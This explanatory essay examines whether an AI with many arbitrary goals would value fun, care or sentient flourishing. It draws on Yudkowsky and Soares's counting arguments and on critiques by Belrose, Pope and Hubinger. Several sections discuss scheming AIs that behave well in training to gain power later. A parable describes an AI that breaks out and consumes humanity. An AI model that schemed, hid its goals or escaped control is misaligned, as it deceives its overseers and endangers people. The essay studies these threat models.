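# Would an AI with many arbitrary goals value fun or sentient flourishing?

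## Utility functions with many terms, and what counts as fun and flourishing

Developers train today's leading artificial intelligence systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system can end up with goals that nobody chose. If such a system became far more capable than any human (a superintelligence), its goals would largely determine what the future contained. One hopeful view is that an AI with hundreds of goals would surely have at least one good one. Its goals might include happiness, play, or a little concern for other minds, and an AI with the resources of many galaxies could pursue even a minor goal on an enormous scale.

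Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think it is a mistake to hope that an AI with many goals would care a little about people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a generous version of this hope, in which an AI has one preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions or billions of others and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. Their best guess is that even this is an illusion. Critics answer that the two assume too much about how training forms goals. The dispute is hard to follow without a model of what it means for an AI to have many goals, and without specifying whether the good in question is fun, sentient flourishing or people getting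 what they want.

### Adding many wants into one score

The usual model of an AI's goals is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The AI takes the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. In this model, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that its choices steer towards that thing, whether or not it feels anything.

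A utility function can have as many concerns in it as one likes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Fake Utility Functions*, made this point against people who proposed to give a superintelligence one simple goal, and he described the human brain as "a thousand shards of desire", none of them derived from the rest. The simplest way to combine many concerns is a weighted sum:

U = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … + wn·fn

Each f measures how much of one thing an outcome contains, and its weight w sets how much that thing counts relative to the others. The things the function adds up are called its terms, or components.

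In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants 200 things. Among them are a not very human sort of symmetry and computer code that uses memory elegantly, and the AI adds all 200 into a score. Cut the 200 down to three, let the third be the laughter of living people, and measure each on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Symmetry (weight 5) | Thrifty code (weight 3) | Laughter (weight 1) | U |
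|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 6 | 0 | 58 |
| Plan B | 6 | 5 | 10 | 55 |

The AI picks Plan A and nobody laughs, although laughter really is one of the things it wants. Raise the weight of laughter from 1 to 2 and Plan B wins by 65 to 58. (Doubling all three weights would change nothing. A weight means something only in comparison with the other weights, and with the scales on which one measures the f's.)

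A plain sum treats the terms as independent, so a little more laughter adds the same amount whatever else is going on. Real preferences often interact. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they suggest that people who want to preserve nature would probably still edit it if they had the power to spare animals from larvae that tunnel through living flesh. The sum is therefore a simplification, and an argument that required strict additivity would be weak.

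The main reason to expect a trained AI with conflicting drives to behave as if it had such a function is that doing otherwise wastes resources. Suppose one drive leads the AI to use three hours of machine time on a symmetrical tile, while another leads it to pass up a tile that would have taken one hour. By making the second tile instead of the first, it could have the same number of tiles and two hours left over. The waste stops only when the AI trades tiles against hours at the same rate everywhere, and a full set of such exchange rates works like a set of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect any training method that makes an AI efficient with scarce resources to push it towards a single score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some score if its choices among gambles obey a few rules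 of consistency, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Their theorem doesn't show that the score splits neatly into weighted terms, which is an extra assumption.

Not everyone accepts the model. Human beings are the most capable agents known, and their preferences are incoherent, as Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) point out in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter that otherwise uses utility functions freely. The theorem describes a consistent agent but does not guarantee that training will produce one.

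Another problem is that the model can fit any behaviour. A program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no consistent ranking of the three. If its options are redescribed as "A when B was the alternative" and so on, a score can match its choices, but that score can't be used to predict any new choice. Perhaps for reasons like these, the researcher Richard Ngo put the meaning of "utility functions" on the agenda when debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky in a published series of conversations. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* objected instead that an agent that maximises a fixed function will never knowingly change it, so nothing it encounters can alter what it finds important. The commenter thought designers should look for something better.

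Yudkowsky and Soares say their AI with 200 wants is an illustration, not a forecast. They acknowledge that real AIs may have messy goals that conflict and change. The weighted sum much more plausibly describes the goals a very capable mind ends up with after it has made its wants consistent than those of a network halfway through training.

### Ends, means and the orthogonality thesis

The terms in the sum stand for terminal values, which are things wanted for their own sake. An instrumental value is something wanted only because it helps to get something else. People open car doors in order to drive somewhere, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that it would be odd to want a drug that made opening them delightful. The standard toy example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), one party says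 such an AI would want to improve itself, control resources and persuade its programmers that it is friendly, but only as means to more paperclips. None of these has its own term in the AI's utility function. An AI that keeps people contented because it needs their factories likewise has no term for contentment, and it loses its reason to keep them contented once it has better factories.

While a mind is forming, it can come to value a means as an end. Exploring was useful to human ancestors, so they evolved a taste for novelty. People now seek novelty whether or not it is useful, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control, a comparison Yudkowsky (2009) draws in *In Praise of Boredom*.

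Something similar could happen in an artificial neural network. In gradient descent, the usual training method, an algorithm measures how far the network's output falls short of some target, calculates a tiny change to each of its billions of numerical parameters that would have improved the output, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes a goal at any step, so the network's goals, if it develops any, are whatever happened to accompany good results. The AI that likes thrifty code may have started liking it when thrift served some other purpose, and kept liking it after that purpose was gone. Such a liking is an uncontrolled term, because training produced it and nobody chose or checked it.

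The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal value. If so, a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily drop a passion for thrifty code because it is silly. Much of the thesis's force comes from how researchers in this field define intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm define it as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They consider contrary evidence from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who observed that criminality among humans falls as IQ rises. They answer that human brains and human societies may well explain the correlation, and that a machine need not have either.

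Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the thesis with an AI that wants only titanium cubes. The AI can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to seek happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it can also predict that there would then be fewer cubes, so it doesn't rebuild itself, just as a person would refuse a pill that caused a lifelong obsession with cubes, no matter how pleased they would be afterwards.

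The thesis concerns only what is possible. Someone can accept it, agree that AIs are not "automatically nice" (as the other party to the Econlib exchange does), and still think that training on human writing makes nice ones rather likely. Whether it does is a separate, empirical question.

### Fun, flourishing and care for others

Yudkowsky uses "fun" almost as a technical term for the varied, engaging and novel experience that makes a life worth living, with pleasure as one ingredient among many. The entry *Fun theory* on the forum LessWrong lists aesthetic stimulation, love, social interaction, learning and challenge alongside pleasure, and warns against building a future around just one of them. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky advises designers of utopias that people should grow smarter, but slowly enough to absorb the changes, and that their world should fully engage their senses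 and bodies as well as their brains.

This theory depends mostly on novelty, which *In Praise of Boredom* tries to define. On this account, an activity has gone stale when it no longer teaches any new insight. Playing the same level of a video game forever is stale even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. Breathing is exempt because it is too basic to vary and supports everything else. Thinking is exempt because the act stays the same while its possible contents are immense. Between those two extremes, people want a steady trickle of new things. Commenters immediately objected that plenty of people are happy to bowl, or to win in the same way year after year. They have a point, because if the definition is stricter than what many people enjoy, a future could fail Yudkowsky's test and still suit many people.

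Sentient flourishing means that conscious beings, human or not, exist and have lives that go well for them. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, extends concern for flourishing to any alien or artificial minds people may one day meet or build.

Caring about other minds means placing terminal value on how things go for them. A mind can understand others without caring about them. *Sympathetic Minds* (Yudkowsky, 2009) distinguishes empathy, defined as predicting another mind by putting one's own into a similar state, from sympathy, which is hurting when the other hurts. A paperclip maximizer that still needed human help could predict people very well, and would treat them as machines with buttons to press. Liking how other creatures look is also different from caring about them. A reply to Soares's post *Cosmopolitan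 values don't come free* gives the example of a person who cares about cows, who wants the actual animals to get what they want and would not be satisfied with beautifully optimised cow-shaped objects.

A world can have some of the three goods without the others. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a machine that maximises pleasure by filling the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. Those minds are happy, and on a view that counts only how a life feels, they flourish as much as anything can, but they have no fun in Yudkowsky's sense. Aliens with a strong, human-like hatred of boredom and no sympathy might make art and games well worth a visit, though like the unsympathetic aliens of *Sympathetic Minds*, they would never cry for a visitor or for each other.

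Care can also exist without fun. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which Yudkowsky cites, machines look after people so thoroughly that people lose control of their own lives. A caring AI need not be conscious, so its own existence might add no flourishing.

Much of what humans value can be present without consciousness. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an optimiser that makes one genuine discovery after another with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is not sure this is possible. The claim that one of an AI's goals is good therefore means little unless it specifies which good.

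### Four questions to ask of a promising term

Return to the AI with a small liking for free people getting what they want. Whether anything good comes of that liking depends on four things, any one of which can sink it. (How probable it is that some term among hundreds passes all four is a matter for calculation, and for dispute.)

A term that people would describe in English as a liking for something good may not refer to that thing, because the AI has only the concept that training gave it, and that concept may have unexpected boundaries. A term for laughter might refer only to a certain sound. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts all life forms almost equally as "people" and therefore builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

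Even when a term refers to something good, the best way to satisfy it may not bring that good about. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of human desires, where a desire is satisfied only if what the person wants happens. The machine could probably score higher by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for the desires they have now. This problem may not show while an AI is weak, because helping people is then the easiest way to satisfy them, but it emerges as the AI gains options. Other terms can make it worse, since an AI that values preserving humans may also have preferences about how to improve them.

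The term may not survive the AI's reflection on its own goals. An agent whose goals already form a weighted sum will protect every term, since losing any of them would lower the score by its current goals. But a term could be lost earlier, while the AI's wants are still unsettled and it is deciding which to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic drive of curiosity might well replace it with an emotionless estimate of what new information is worth. They mostly do not expect a liking for free people to last through self-modification either. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), goes further, arguing that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, at the limit of capability and under reflection, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human interests. These are predictions about minds that nobody has yet observed, so they deserve less confidence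 than the point about rewiring, which depends only on a literal reading of the goal.

Last, the term must carry enough weight to affect what the AI does. In the example above, laughter had a term but lost by three points. The outcome depends on how an AI divides its resources among its terms, and this is a source of much of the optimism, since even a billionth of the reachable universe would be a very large home. But a low weight on exactly the right thing differs from a high weight on something slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that getting some good values into an AI is more likely to produce the second. An AI could give every star to something slightly wrong and leave nobody better off, whereas a modest share of the stars given to real flourishing could support many billions of good lives.

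## The argument that arbitrary terms would leave human values out

A term has to refer to something good before its weight or its survival can matter. Yudkowsky argues that terms nobody chose would almost never get that far, however many of them there were. He has made the argument in pieces since 2009. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Training will leave a powerful AI wanting many different things.
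2. Nobody will have chosen or checked those things.
3. The range of things a mind could want is vast.
4. Human values are a tiny part of that range, and accidents of human evolution settled which part.
5. Nothing else pulls the AI's wants towards that part.
6. So, almost certainly, none of the AI's wants is a human value.

People who hope for one good want among hundreds usually accept that the wants will be many and that nobody will control them.

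This is a counting argument: it infers that human values are an unlikely outcome because they make up a tiny part of a vast range of possibilities. Counting cases doesn't give a probability by itself. Very few of the possible orders of a deck of cards run from ace to king in each suit, but a new deck does because a machine put it in that order. The premise that nothing else influences what the AI wants is meant to rule out any similar process that would favor some wants over others, and critics attack this premise most.

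### Where the premises come from

The claims that the range is large and the target small go back to *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it were shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. By "fragile" Yudkowsky means that value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would ruin everything. He doesn't claim this of every dimension. A mind that lacked only the human dislike of repetition, for instance, might replay one excellent experience forever.

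The economist Robin Hanson, who had read the preceding posts and still disagreed, asked whether, on this view, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that it only looks like luck because people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them. This seems right, but for the same reason, the human case can't show that human-like values are rare. It is one outcome of an unknown process, and whoever came out of that process would have approved of the result.

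Yudkowsky made the claims about training most clearly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects a network to pick up various drives that merely correlated with doing well on its loss function, the formula that scores its output in training. He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like ice cream. As the system grows more intelligent, he thinks, the drives will settle into some coherent set of wants, and for most such sets, the best way to arrange the universe would have no people in it. Even if a text-predicting AI wanted exactly what its developers trained it to do, which he doesn't expect, the universe with the most predictable text would not contain humans.

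Patel suggested that such an AI might keep humans as a source of data. Yudkowsky replied that without humans there would be nothing to predict, and so no need for the data. He added that anyone can invent a motive that only thriving humans would satisfy, but each added detail makes the story less probable. This is a good reply to any one story, but many improbable stories can add up to a considerable probability. People who hope for one good goal among hundreds are relying on this.

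The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI with 200 wants, none of them humanlike. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate this, so the example shows that such a mind could function well, but not that training would produce one.

They expect something of the kind because of how human feelings developed. They suggest that pain probably began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain, and that evolution later built a general system of pleasure and pain on top of such reflexes. Scientists still debate why humour evolved, but whatever it did for human ancestors seems to have been very specific. A mind with a different history, they argue, would achieve the same useful results by other means, and if it did not start with some care for humour or friendship, it would not develop any. They allow that language models may come to value some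 useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that a familiar value could be among them, though they think that unlikely.

### What to treat as equally likely

Near the end of the interview, Patel complained that Yudkowsky's theory made one extraordinary prediction, the end of humanity, and hardly any others that people could check beforehand. Yudkowsky answered by comparing the prediction to a lottery. Someone who knows nothing about the draw should spread their uncertainty evenly over all the possible numbers, which makes them nearly certain that any given ticket will lose. (If the lottery draws six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations.) That near-certainty seems to require special knowledge only to someone who gives winning and losing equal odds because they are the two possible outcomes. In his view, people make the same mistake when they say that an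 AI could turn out good or evil, so the odds must be about even, because he thought good outcomes were a narrow part of a much wider range. He had summed up the problem with a random lottery ticket as "big space, small target, poor aim" as early as 2009, in the discussion below *Value is Fragile*.

A maximum-entropy distribution spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, but the result depends on which quantity it is spread over. Suppose that all anyone knows about a titanium cube is that its edge is no longer than 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, there is a one in two chance that the edge is under 1 centimetre. But the volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is one in eight, even though both calculations start from the same knowledge about the cube.

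Yudkowsky changed his starting assumption during the conversation. He first said that a person who is really unsure about the future should treat most arrangements of the solar system's molecules as equally probable. Humans are absent from nearly all of them, so that person would predict that humans will almost certainly be gone. He said that things were not actually that bad and that he was only illustrating a point. Taken literally, the same reasoning would show that almost certainly nobody will be alive tomorrow morning. When Patel objected, Yudkowsky offered a different assumption, in which every computation that could be run over the solar system is equally likely to be what the AI maximises. Patel pointed out that people know what the loss function and the training data look like, even if these guarantee nothing about the resulting drives. Yudkowsky said that humans had come out pretty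 different from their own loss function. Patel thought that if AIs ended up as close to their training target as humans are to evolution's, the world might be very good.

When pressed further, Yudkowsky said that aliens who had watched 10,000 planets build AI would know fairly well how the AIs tend to turn out. Humans haven't watched any, so they can say only that an AI will end up in some strange place around its loss function. He was willing to guess about other evolved species, saying he wouldn't be surprised if aliens felt a surge of pleasure when mating or loved some food that wasn't very nutritious, and that they might play something like Go, though not chess.

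This is far from treating all possible goals as equally likely. If goals scatter around whatever the training aimed at, it matters a great deal how close human values lie to that point and how wide the scatter is. In 2009, one commenter on *Value is Fragile* complained that its central claim was not properly defined, because nobody had said how to list the possible utility functions or sample from them. The complaint still has force, because a lottery drum gives every ball the same chance and nobody has identified a counterpart for trained minds. The lottery comparison does refute the view that the odds must be even because there are two outcomes, but it doesn't establish how small the chance is.

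### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that the AI has n terms and that each has the same probability p of being a value of the right kind. Suppose too that the terms are independent, so that learning what one of them is tells nobody anything about the rest. One term misses with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

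1 − (1 − p)^n

For an AI with 200 terms, this gives:

| Chance that a given term is right (p) | Chance that at least one of 200 is right | Number of terms needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | about 690,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002% | about 690 million |

An even chance of a hit requires about 0.69 divided by p terms. When n times p is small, the chance of a hit is very nearly n times p, so doubling the number of terms roughly doubles it.

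An AI with 200 wants would probably have at least one good one if p, the chance that any given want is good, is 1 in 100, but would be very unlikely to if p is 1 in 10,000. Even a billion wants wouldn't make a good one likely for every value of p, although if p were one in a billion, the AI would have a 63% chance of at least one.

The table also helps with another exchange from the interview, in which Patel asked whether training on human text at least made a good result more likely than a process uninfluenced by human psychology would. Yudkowsky answered that it was perhaps ten times likelier, but that ten times nearly nothing is still nearly nothing. People who agree on the tenfold increase can still disagree about whether it matters, because that depends on the starting value of p. If p starts at 1 in a billion, Yudkowsky is right, because a tenfold increase only raises the chance of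 a hit to 0.0002%. If p starts at 1 in 1,000, the same increase raises the chance from 18% to 87%.

### Complexity and the number of bits

Yudkowsky thinks that p is tiny because human values take a lot of information to specify. He wrote in 2009 that if the information that aims an AI at the target disappears, the good outcome disappears too. We can measure this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that it takes K bits to distinguish a value from everything else a mind could want, and that training settles each bit as if by a coin toss. Then p is 1 in 2^K, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten bits, 1 in a million for twenty, and 1 in a billion for thirty.

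The chance of hitting a human value rises at most in proportion to the number of terms, while each added bit of complexity cuts it in half. Two hundred terms make up for fewer than eight bits. A value that took 100 bits to specify, about as much information as a computer normally uses to store a dozen letters, would have a p of about 1 in 10^30. An AI would need nearly 10^30 terms to have even odds of hitting it. If anything like this calculation applies, having many terms gives an AI no realistic chance of hitting on a human value.

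Whether the argument applies is less clear. The number of bits needed to specify a value depends on the language used to describe it. Defining kindness from scratch might take a book, but a mind that already had the concept could specify it in a few bits, and an AI trained on human writing may well have it. The whole result also depends on the assumption that training sets goals as if by tossing coins.

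One commenter on *Value is Fragile* doubted that the detail in human values was worth preserving. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. The commenter argued that if someone threw them all away, knowing that the aim was to win at chess would be enough to build something as good. Human values might likewise be the working details of some simpler goal. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had taken joy in the 8,000 parts themselves, whether or not they won games, the parts would have been its real goal and losing them would have been a disaster. The reply fits human beings better, because people who love music don't think of it as an approximation of something else that evolution favored, and they would not accept that other thing in exchange. So finding what human values are "for" probably wouldn't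 reduce the number of bits needed to specify them, though that number might still be small for a mind that already has the right concepts.

### What counts as a hit

The probability p depends on what one is hoping for, though the calculation treats it as one number. In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky gave rough estimates for three traits. He thought an evolved alien species had a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of a human-like desire for novelty, and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer that arose through careless programming or from self-improving code, his estimates for the same three traits were medium, low and low. A commenter noted that he had not given reasons for these estimates.

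So even Yudkowsky didn't put the chance of something like pleasure in a machine as low as one in a billion, though having pleasure is different from valuing it, and the estimates predate modern language models. His pessimism is about a more demanding target. He has described a good future as one of conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the AI's 200 terms has a 1 in 100 chance of securing consciousness, and the same chance for care and for fun, all independently. If different terms can secure the three, the chance of getting all of them is 65%. If a single term has to secure all three, the chance is one in a million for each term and 0.02% for the AI as a whole.

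The second calculation is the right one if an AI can satisfy its wants separately. It might build minds that feel pleasure in one place and arrange endless variety in another, with nobody there to enjoy it. The fragility of value makes the demanding target the relevant one. Someone who thinks a universe of simple, contented minds would be a fairly good result can use a larger p without disagreeing with Yudkowsky about how training works.

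Another way to widen the target is to include values that aren't specifically human. Yudkowsky and Soares already do this, since they also care about alien and artificial minds. But they argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that most possible minds would not return that concern, and that the first superintelligence would probably take resources in a way that left no room for anyone else's perspective. Counting all kinds of minds widens the target by an unknown amount. It certainly includes many futures that a twenty-first-century human would find bizarre, so a p estimated for human values alone is too low for what Yudkowsky and Soares care about.

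### When the terms are not independent

Terms that come from the same training run, on the same data, are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 1% of training runs give an AI human-like wants throughout and the other 99% give it none. Any given term still has a 1% chance of being good. But because either all of an AI's 200 terms are good or none are, the chance that it has at least one good term is also 1%, compared with 87% if the terms were independent.

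Yudkowsky made this point about AI safety in the interview, when Patel asked whether having many approaches meant that one of them was bound to work. Yudkowsky said that a set of approaches is not a set of independent chances. If it were, people could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for 10,000 ideas and be sure that one would succeed. Someone who relies on the number of an AI's wants needs to explain why those wants are different from the 10,000 ideas.

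The pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on the terms being independent, because the chance of at least one hit is at most n times p however the terms are related. With 200 terms and a p of one in a billion, that chance is at most 1 in 5 million. Someone who expects a hit because there are many terms must assume both a reasonably large p and a good deal of independence, while Yudkowsky must assume only a tiny p.

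But he needs to be very sure of it. Suppose someone is 90% confident that p is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 10% chance that training works differently and p is 1 in 100. The chance of at least one good term is then a tenth of 87%, or nearly 9%, and almost all of that comes from the 10% of doubt. So someone who wants to say "almost certainly none" has to be almost certain that nothing pulls an AI's wants towards human values, which counting possible minds cannot establish.

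Patel raised a similar worry when he asked whether Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate of the chance of survival allowed for errors in his model. Yudkowsky said that his model surely had many errors, but that it would take an unusual one to make everything work out better. He compared this to engineers who understand rockets poorly, whose rocket doesn't fly twice as far as they calculated on half the fuel. The comparison is apt if nearly any mistake would spoil good values, as it would a rocket landing, but that is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks that training on human writing tends to produce human-like wants would say that Yudkowsky may be making one specific mistake about what training does, and that if he is, things could easily go better than he expects.

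### The puppet shows

Some people take comfort in the thought that an AI's goals would at least be complex. They reason that a paperclip maximizer is dreary because it wants only one simple thing, while a mind with hundreds of interacting wants might make a rich and surprising world. Soares replied with a parable in 2023, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a lightly edited version.

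An engineer is turning up the computing power on a next-token predictor, a system that learns by predicting the next fragment of text. The engineer doubts that the AI will be obsessed with a single thing. A colleague replies that humans would seem obsessed to a mind that wanted titanium cubes. Humans would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations without sparing one for cubes, and the different lives there would look much the same to that mind. The engineer then argues that the AI's values surely won't be simple, and that this is good news for anyone who values complexity. Then an egg timer rings. The AI breaks out, burns humanity and the rest of the living world for fuel, and dismantles the stars, including some that young alien civilisations depend on.

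In this story, the AI spends everything it has captured on puppet shows. Vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances whose exaggerated features satisfy some abstract drives that the AI acquired in training. Nobody is watching, since the AI never had feelings and took itself apart long ago because staying to watch was not an efficient way to get more shows. But the puppets never repeat an utterance, and many utterances depend so delicately on what is happening nearby that the shows are complex in the technical sense. Soares asks, with heavy irony, whether this makes it a happy tale.

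The parable is effective against the engineer because nearly everything that takes as long to describe as human values is also complex. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 100 bits, for example, can be shortened by ten bits or more. So if we learn that an AI's goals are complex, we learn almost nothing about which complex goals they are.

Soares also concedes, perhaps without meaning to, that training pulled the AI's wants towards human things, since the puppets in his story are shaped a little like people. Training didn't pull them far enough, but the AI's goals are still closer to human values than a random draw from all possible goals would be. The chance that a term matches a human value then depends on how much of that value training has already specified. If a value takes 100 bits to specify, and training on human data gets 90 of them right and leaves the other ten to chance, each term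 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, and an AI with 200 independent terms has an 18% chance of at least one match. If training gets 95 of the bits right, the chance of at least one match rises to over 99%.

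## The objection that an AI's goals are not drawn at random

In his counting argument, Yudkowsky assumes that nobody chose the AI's goals, then estimates their chances as if they were drawn at random from everything a mind could want. Critics mostly accept the assumption but reject the estimate, because counting possible goals doesn't account for how likely training is to produce each one. An outcome that nobody chooses can still be predictable. Nearly every grain of table salt is a small cube, for example, because sodium and chlorine pack together in a regular grid. Similarly, a system that learns from human writing and human approval may be far more likely to acquire some goals than others.

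Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this reasoning to a favourite creationist argument, which holds that evolution could never have found the useful proteins because hardly any of the possible ones do anything useful. The creationists' mistake is to treat evolution as a series of random draws. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who knows that training selects and builds his case on what selection did to humans. But it does show that his case requires a process that is very good at finding capable minds and yet almost never gives them wants that humans would share.

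### Equal chances under different descriptions

Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities gives them all the same probability. This works for lottery tickets, but for the titanium cube it gave one answer when applied to edge length and another when applied to volume. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a case with three answers.

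Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, works through three ways of picking the chord:

| Way of picking the chord | The chord is longer than a side if | Probability |
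|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | with a corner at the first point, the second falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | the point lies in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | the midpoint lies in a central circle half as wide, with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

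Each method spreads the uncertainty evenly over a different feature of the chord. The answers differ because "at random" doesn't specify how to draw the chord, and the geometry of circles can't specify it either.

The post's author thinks that claims about the goals of future AIs often have the same gap. One could list goals by the English words for them, by the length of the shortest program that specifies them, or by the network parameter settings that produce them. Sampling evenly from one list means sampling very unevenly from another. The author compares this to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

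One commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost none of the ways to assign probabilities to possible minds give much weight to minds that value human happiness. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, which has the same weakness. The commenter then argued more concretely that, of all the parameter settings of an enormous neural network that yield a superintelligence, surely only a vanishing fraction would be friendly. In the commenter's view, making friendliness likely would require putting a lot of very specific information into the distribution.

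The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could build an organism at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Most would build something like a blob of brain, yet legs weren't hard for evolution to produce. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that produces AIs that spare humans, so the author thinks the raw fraction of possible AIs that would spare humans is some evidence, but not much.

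The commenter is right that an AI needs specific information to be friendly, but training supplies a huge amount of specific information, nearly all of it about people. The two sides disagree about whether that information shapes the AI's goals or only its knowledge.

### Why neural networks don't just memorise

The best-known attack on counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It criticizes an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a "schemer". According to the argument, an AI that behaves well for innocent reasons needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal is a reason to behave well until training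 is over. If so, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, so it fails on new examples. A network that has learned the pattern must give particular answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give any answers. There are therefore vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the pattern, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

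The objection's main example is an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. A function could give any answers to the other 99,999,008 and still have a perfect training record. Among functions with a perfect record, the share that would get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Real networks learn to add anyway. Wider networks, which can express more of the useless functions, usually do better on new problems than narrow ones.

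Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can also implement the useless functions. Goldstein's group added a term to the training formula that rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other examples. Many of these bad networks had parameter settings close to those of good ones. In one case, ordinary training passed through a region full of solutions that scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, and ended at one that scored 98.5%.

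This is a very good argument against counting behaviours. Anyone who counts the things a network could do outside its training data and concludes that most are bad must explain why the same count fails for addition. But the argument doesn't show that training favours goals humans would like. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and that estimate requires positive evidence about which networks training tends to produce. They sketch some of this evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming.

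Much of Yudkowsky's case would still hold even if the rate of scheming were only 0.1%. An AI with odd wants could behave well in training without pretending, because helping people may be the easiest way to satisfy those wants until it has better options.

### What the count should be a count of

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that the parallel argument should be based on the number of ways to build a network rather than the number of ways it could behave. He argued that a simple behaviour can be built in many more ways than a complicated one.

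Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no switches. The rule for addition needs five, and the remaining 15 can be in any position, so 32,768 different settings all add correctly. A memorising network needs 12 switches to store its training answers, and the other eight determine how it answers new questions, so there are 256 different memorisers with one setting each. Memorisers therefore outnumber the rule by 256 to 1 if we count behaviours, but settings that follow the rule outnumber settings that memorise by 128 to 1.

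So a count of settings can survive the comparison with overfitting. But Hubinger himself has said that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to carry out such a count effectively for goals.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender of the counting argument made a general case for it. A specification that reads "the goal is" and then picks up whatever random material comes next is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". It also covers aardvarks, abacuses and everything else in the dictionary. On this view, simplicity and counting both favor goals other than helpfulness. A critic asked what counting adds once one weighs goals by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong.

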